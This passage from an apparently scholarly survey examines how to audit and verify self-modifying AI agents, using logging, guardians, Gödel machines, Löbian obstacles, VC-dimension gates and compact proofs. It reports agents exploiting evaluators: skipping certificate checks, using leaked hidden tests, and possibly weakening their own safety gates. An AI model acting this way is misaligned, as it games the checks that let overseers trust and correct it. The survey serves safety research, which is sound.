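Suppose 92% of explanations hold in the copies without updates, 80% under the old mechanism and 60% under the new one. Of the 40 points lost, 8 come from repeating the test, 12 from ordinary updates and 20 from the revision. An auditor who followed only the revised system might blame the revision for all 40.

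Hyperagents used a similar design to this one to measure a different outcome. The researchers held a meta agent fixed, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the first. The task was grading Olympiad mathematics, which was new to all the meta agents. Over five runs, the original meta agent produced a median gain of zero, while meta agents that had evolved on other tasks produced large gains. The evolved meta agents began with their own task agents, so the starting points differed, but a further test indicated that nearly all the benefit came from the meta agents. The researchers measured only task performance. To measure explanations as well, they would need the models' weights, which they couldn't access because the models were closed.

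The experiment would take a lot of computation if each copy had to repeat the same history. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes software that could avoid this by recording every event in an agent's run, including each answer from the model. Researchers can then branch the run at any point without rerunning the earlier steps. A branch that starts at step 150 of 200 runs only the last 50 steps. Nakajima discusses self-improving agents as a possible use but does not test one.

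### Practical safeguards and the evidence for them

Logging is the most developed of the practical proposals. In Nakajima's system, a change to the agent's rules is an entry in a log that the agent can add to but not rewrite. The software reconstructed a demonstration run of 671 events exactly, so the record-keeping works, at least on a small scale. Auditors often have far less complete records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. ADAS's published records do not show which agent descended from which, so Wang and colleagues could not trace inheritance in that system.

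Developers could also sign each log entry digitally, so that outsiders would notice if someone altered it later. But if the harness records a perfect score that the agent never earned, the signed log will still contain the false score. Developers therefore need to protect the part of the system that measures the result as well as the part that stores it.

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can edit its tools, prompts and even its strategy for improvement, but cannot erase its history. A separate program outside the agent's reach, the guardian, decides whether each new version takes effect. By default, the guardian checks only that the new code builds, so a version with the certificate flaw would pass. The published tests report costs and completed tasks. In a series of game runs, Exo cost 12–53% less than two other agents. The tests do not measure how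 many harmful changes a guardian would stop.

An evaluator can also fail without anyone editing it. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno found that the hidden tests and model solutions were still in the project's version history, where Sonnet 4.5 discovered and used them. The researchers fixed the leak, and the developers of Hyperagents confirmed it. In the certificate experiments, the agents did not need to touch the evaluator because it worked as designed but rewarded the wrong behaviour. An evaluator therefore needs both protection from the agent and an independent check of what it rewards.

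With re-audit triggers, developers would know when an old audit no longer counts. Any change to the evaluator, permissions or update mechanism could require a new audit, as could a certain number of smaller changes. The tampering audit gives some support for choosing triggers separately for each system, because the kinds of tampering differed so much. It also gives a reason to review early versions carefully, because their faults can last for the whole run. None of these studies tested a set of triggers. The closest evidence is a study by Shi and colleagues, cited by Roesner and Kohno, in which even limited supervision by simulated humans substantially reduced the loss of safety as agents evolved.

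Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, doubt that an explanation of a model's internals should decide whether people may use it. They compare AI to surgery, where hospitals trust surgeons because of exams, supervision, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence, without knowing how a surgeon's brain reaches each decision. They also cite a clinical study in which a model's internals registered hazards 53 percentage points more often than its answers reflected them, so finding a hazard represented inside the model did not ensure that the model acted on it.

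In place of an explanation, they propose a standard called Verification Coverage. It asks whether a particular use of AI stays within its authorised domain, whether someone can check the outputs, whether anyone monitors failures, who is accountable, whether affected people can appeal, and whether there is a plan for withdrawing the system. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, and the lowest one decides:

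$$\text{VC}_{\min} = \min(v_1, \ldots, v_6)$$

A system that meets five of the six requirements averages 0.83, but its result is 0 and it should not be authorised. Konrad and colleagues present this as a reporting standard, not a validated score.

The comparison with surgeons is weaker for an agent that rewrites itself. A surgeon's licence is useful because the person who passed the exam is the person who operates, but an agent may have rewritten itself several times since its exam by the time anyone relies on it. Oversight would therefore have to depend more on monitoring and the power to withdraw the licence. The standard would also need to state which version of the agent each answer describes, and which changes invalidate that answer.

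A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. If a developer has to make that argument before training starts, nobody can test the model because it does not exist yet. For a self-modifying system, the developer would have to argue that every version the update mechanism might accept will be safe. Tests on earlier versions can support that argument, but they are not enough unless the developer can also limit the permitted changes and prove something about all of them.

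## Could mathematical proof take the place of inspection?

Unlike a test, a proof can cover versions of a system that do not exist yet. If a developer could prove that an update mechanism accepts only safe changes, nobody would have to examine every successor. The idea long predates today's self-modifying agents. Its purest form is the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will help.

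### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program with two parts. One part works on the machine's tasks, and the other searches for proofs about the machine itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, initial code, environment and utility function *u*, which is typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

The proof searcher produces candidate replacement programs together with proofs. Before a replacement can run, a checking routine tests whether the proof ends in a "target theorem" of the form

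$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

The initial code allows rewrites only in this way, but a replacement that passes can overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the checking routine. The right-hand side already includes every better rewrite the machine might find by waiting, so a small improvement that would block a larger one fails the test if the machine would do better to wait.

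Some target theorems could be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is an edit that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine does not need to calculate the exact utility with or without the edit if it can show that making the edit takes almost no time compared with the time it saves.

Most useful changes to a modern agent are much harder to prove beneficial. For a coding agent, the axioms would have to describe users, websites and other people's software well enough to prove that a new way of editing files raises the expected reward. The axioms can allow for uncertainty by listing many possible environments, but a rewrite that helps in one may do harm in another.

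Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that any consistent set of axioms of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some helpful changes, as well as any whose proofs it can't find in time. Listing all possible proofs in order of size takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each program a share of the time equal to its prior probability. A program of 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 possibilities, has a probability of $10^{-20}$. The search can therefore take up to about $10^{20}$ times as long as the program itself, which is about three million years for a program that runs for a microsecond.

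*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out the further difficulty that AI's recent success came after the field moved from logic to statistical learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids these difficulties by relying on tests, but it lacks the guarantee that a proof would provide.

Even a working Gödel machine would not be safe by default, because its proofs concern only the utility function. If that function measured solved tasks but not security, the machine could correctly prove that it should stop checking website certificates.

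### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people conclude from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, that proofs about AI behaviour are impossible in general. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

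No procedure can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the word "delete". For any program *P*, we can build a new program that runs *P* with its output suppressed and then outputs "delete". The new program outputs the word if and only if *P* eventually stops. If a procedure could always tell whether a program outputs "delete", it could therefore also always tell whether a program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

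The theorem still allows a proof that one particular program never outputs "delete". A procedure can also be correct every time it answers yes or no, as long as it sometimes answers "don't know". A self-modifying system could use such a procedure and reject every change that the procedure cannot prove safe. The system would reject some harmless changes, but it would not need to classify every possible program.

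The theorem also depends on programs that can run forever or accept infinitely many inputs. An auditor who only needs to know what a program does in its first million steps on a given input can find out by running it for a million steps. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about his machine, which faces a limited number of events in its lifetime. A neural network with a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so an auditor could in principle try them all.

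In practice there are far too many prompts to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a fixed network, then, the obstacle to a proof is the amount of computation it would take, not undecidability.

### Why an agent cannot approve all its successor's proofs

A system that modifies itself only after a proof may try to build a successor that also acts only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this case in their 2013 work on "tiling" agents. A property tiles if agents maintain it through each self-modification.

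Suppose an agent and its successor each take an action only if the formal system *T* proves that the action will achieve a goal *G*. Let $\varphi_b$ be the statement "if the successor takes action *b*, *G* will be achieved", and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "*T* proves $\varphi$".

1. The successor will take action *b* only if *T* proves $\varphi_b$.
2. The first agent wants to prove, before it builds the successor, that the successor's actions will achieve *G*. It does not know which actions these will be.
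3. It therefore needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true, which means proving $\Box\varphi_b \rightarrow \varphi_b$ for every action *b*.
4. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then *T* proves $\varphi$.
5. The first agent can therefore complete step 3 only for actions that *T* already proves will achieve *G*. If *T* proved the principle for every statement, it would prove it for "0 = 1", and so *T* would also prove that 0 = 1.

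Löb's theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "$\varphi$ is false" to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that *T* does not prove $\varphi$, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. So *T* contradicts "$\varphi$ is false" and therefore proves $\varphi$.

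This "Löbian obstacle" prevents the first agent from approving all of its successor's proofs in advance, but it does not mean that those proofs are wrong. The first agent can still prove particular facts about its successor's code, or check each proof as it arrives.

An AI can partly avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation then loses some strength, so a line of agents that starts with ten levels of strength runs out after ten generations. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become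 inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in this way, and constructs two that avoid the problem.

Another approach is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic preservation results for agents that maximise expected utility.

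Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It learns to rely on its own later estimates. Roughly, if it were given that its later probability for a statement would be 90%, its current probability would also be about 90%. But this holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

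In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) suggest that a system for weighing heuristic arguments might also be able to trust itself. A heuristic argument supports an estimate that later arguments can overturn, so Löb's theorem does not seem to apply. They call this plausible but have not proved it.

### When self-modification costs an agent its ability to learn

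A more recent theorem concerns systems that learn from data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove that doing so would immediately increase its utility. Such changes could remove the conditions under which the agent can reliably learn from examples, a risk they call "utility–learning tension".

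Learning is reliable here if, given enough examples, the agent will very probably choose a rule almost as good as the best one available to it. The number of examples needed must not depend on where the data come from. Whether this is possible depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the size of the largest group of points for which every possible yes-or-no labelling is produced by some rule in the set.

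For example, suppose an agent classifies points on a line according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. Polynomials of degree up to 9 can produce any labelling of 10 points, so their VC dimension is 10. If the agent has seen only 10 points, it can fit them perfectly even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next point correctly.

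Now let the agent raise the degree by one whenever this improves its score. Each change may look justified, but without a limit on the degree, the agent can eventually fit any finite set of examples. The theorem covers every rule the agent could reach through its own changes. If $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ are the sets of rules available to its possible versions, reliable learning is guaranteed if and only if there is a finite *K* with

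$$\text{VC}(H_1 \cup H_2 \cup \cdots) \leq K$$

Limiting each version separately is not enough. A version with only one fixed rule has a VC dimension of 0. But if the agent can replace that rule with any other, the union of all its possible versions contains every rule, and the VC dimension of that union may be infinite.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the loss from any error is bounded, and that the agent changes one part of itself at a time. To show that an agent would cross the boundary, Wang, Dorchen and Jin also assume that its utility function directly rewards flexibility and that a more flexible version is always available. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can cross the boundary, but not how likely this is. Any agent on a fixed computer has a finite VC dimension anyway, though that dimension may be so large that the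 guarantee requires more data than anyone could collect.

They propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates. The new version must stay within a fixed set of rules with VC dimension at most *K*, and it must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Here $\tau$ is the improvement the developer requires, and $\varepsilon$ allows for chance. For *n* validation examples and a failure probability of $\delta$, it is roughly

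$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Suppose *K* is 100, $\delta$ is 5%, *n* is 10,000 and the unknown constant in the formula is 1. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.10, so a change has to cut the error by more than 20 percentage points to be accepted. To accept changes that cut it by a little over two points, the developer would need about a million validation examples.

The gates also limit how many times the agent can change. If its error starts at 30%, the best possible error is 10%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the gates can accept at most 20 changes.

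The guarantee holds only while the gates remain intact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can edit its gates may have a reason to weaken them. The gates then need protection, and whatever protects them may need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

None of this guarantees that an explanation stays faithful or that a system is safe. Modern networks often learn much better than worst-case theory predicts, so an agent outside the boundary might still learn well. But *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) connects the result to oversight by treating human feedback on bad behaviour as a set of examples to learn from. If an agent changes itself too freely, a finite number of corrections may no longer teach it how to behave in new cases.

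### Proofs about trained networks

Interpretability can reduce the computation needed to prove facts about networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and one attention head, and was right about 99.9% of the time. The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on that accuracy.

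They first worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give a number smaller by 1, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The head then copies that number to the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

A brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs, without using this explanation. A shorter proof uses the model's structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A mathematical property of one-layer attention guarantees that if the model is right on all the simpler inputs that correspond to a given input, it is right on that input too. An even shorter proof also relies on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

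| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved (average) | Quantities the explanation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Uses the model's structure | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Uses nearly the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Going from the second proof to the third reduces the computation by much less, and the third guarantees a much lower accuracy. The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantees fall because the shorter proofs leave out more detail and have to assume the worst about whatever they leave out.

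Gross and colleagues compare this to a pessimistic form of ablation, in which the unexplained parts of a model take whatever values would most reduce its performance. The proofs can therefore help grade explanations. When proofs of the same length simplified the attention pattern, they generally established a higher accuracy for models that fit the simplification more closely.

The same pessimism is the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 1 in a random direction. The errors will largely cancel, leaving a total of around 10, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case must allow for 100. When the researchers simplified several of the model's matrices separately instead of simplifying their product, the error they had to allow for grew by orders of magnitude, and the proof established nothing useful. One remedy they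 suggest is to replace worst-case proofs with the heuristic arguments that Christiano, Neyman and Xu study, which would give an estimate instead of a guarantee.

Their models also lacked the layers that do much of the computation in ordinary transformers. The proofs concern average accuracy, which is of limited use to an auditor looking for rare failures. A proof of 95.3% accuracy still allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and does not identify them. To prove that a model never deceives anyone, an auditor would first need a mathematical definition of deception.

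*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of a model's mechanism, including explanations found by other methods. A program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a level of performance that the model is guaranteed to reach. A higher guaranteed level suggests that the explanation is more accurate, and a shorter calculation suggests that it is simpler. The guarantee for the certified circuits described earlier covers the circuit's stability, not the model's performance.

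### What has to be proved again after a change

A proof about one set of weights does not cover another, but an auditor may be able to reuse most of the work. In their proofs, Gross and colleagues first show that a certain calculation gives a valid lower limit for any model with the same architecture, then run that calculation on a particular model's weights. After retraining, the auditor would repeat only the calculation. The researchers did something similar when they applied the same proof strategies to all 151 models, each trained from different random weights.

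If retraining gives the model a new mechanism, the calculation still returns a true lower limit, but probably a low one. This is an advantage over reusing a circuit, where an outdated explanation can keep a good score. Someone still has to investigate whether the limit is low because the model has become worse or because the explanation no longer fits. If the architecture changes, the general argument may also fail, and the auditor would then need a new one.

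An alternative is to prove something that does not depend on the weights. A proof-checked permission is a limit on what a system may do, together with a proof that the surrounding code enforces that limit. Computer scientists developed a similar idea, "proof-carrying code", in the 1990s. A program from an untrusted source comes with a proof that it follows certain rules, and a small checker verifies the proof before the program runs.

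For a self-modifying agent, every request to write a file could pass through a short program called a gate. The developer would prove that

$$\text{for every possible model output } o,\quad \text{gate}(o) \text{ never writes to the evaluator's files}$$

The proof covers every possible output, so it remains valid however the model retrains itself. Only a change to the gate, or to the software and hardware it relies on, requires a new proof.

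Proofs of this kind can also cover a line of successors. If the first version stays within the permission, and each accepted change comes with a proof that the next version will too, then every version stays within it. This argument does not weaken as changes accumulate, unlike confidence in an explanation that nobody has rechecked.

Relying on proof requires a checker that the agent can't replace. With a fixed checker, the Löbian obstacle does not arise, because nobody has to approve the successor's proofs in advance. The agent can rewrite its proof search, since the checker will reject any invalid proof the search produces. If the agent could also rewrite the checker, someone would have to prove that the new checker accepts only valid proofs, and the agent could not prove this in general for a checker that uses the agent's own formal system. Pu and colleagues similarly warn that if an improvement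 mechanism can modify access controls, developers have to reassess whether existing protections still work.

The auditor also has to know that the running system is the one the proof describes. Comparing the files can show that nobody has swapped the weights, but not that the weights came from the declared code and data. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes that outsiders should be able to repeat the training and get a bit-for-bit identical model. One of the proposal's seven requirements, "recursive verifiability", is partly a response to systems that rewrite their own training code. Hatta cites a method that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model, but notes that the cost of retraining makes exact reproduction particularly hard for large language models.

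A permission limits where a system can act, but not what it does within those limits. The agents that learned to skip certificate checks were doing their job of writing code, so a proof that they never touched the evaluator would have been correct but would not have prevented the flaw. A proof can also fail in practice if it leaves out part of the real system. For example, an agent proven unable to reach the internet through one connection may still reach it through another that the proof does not cover.
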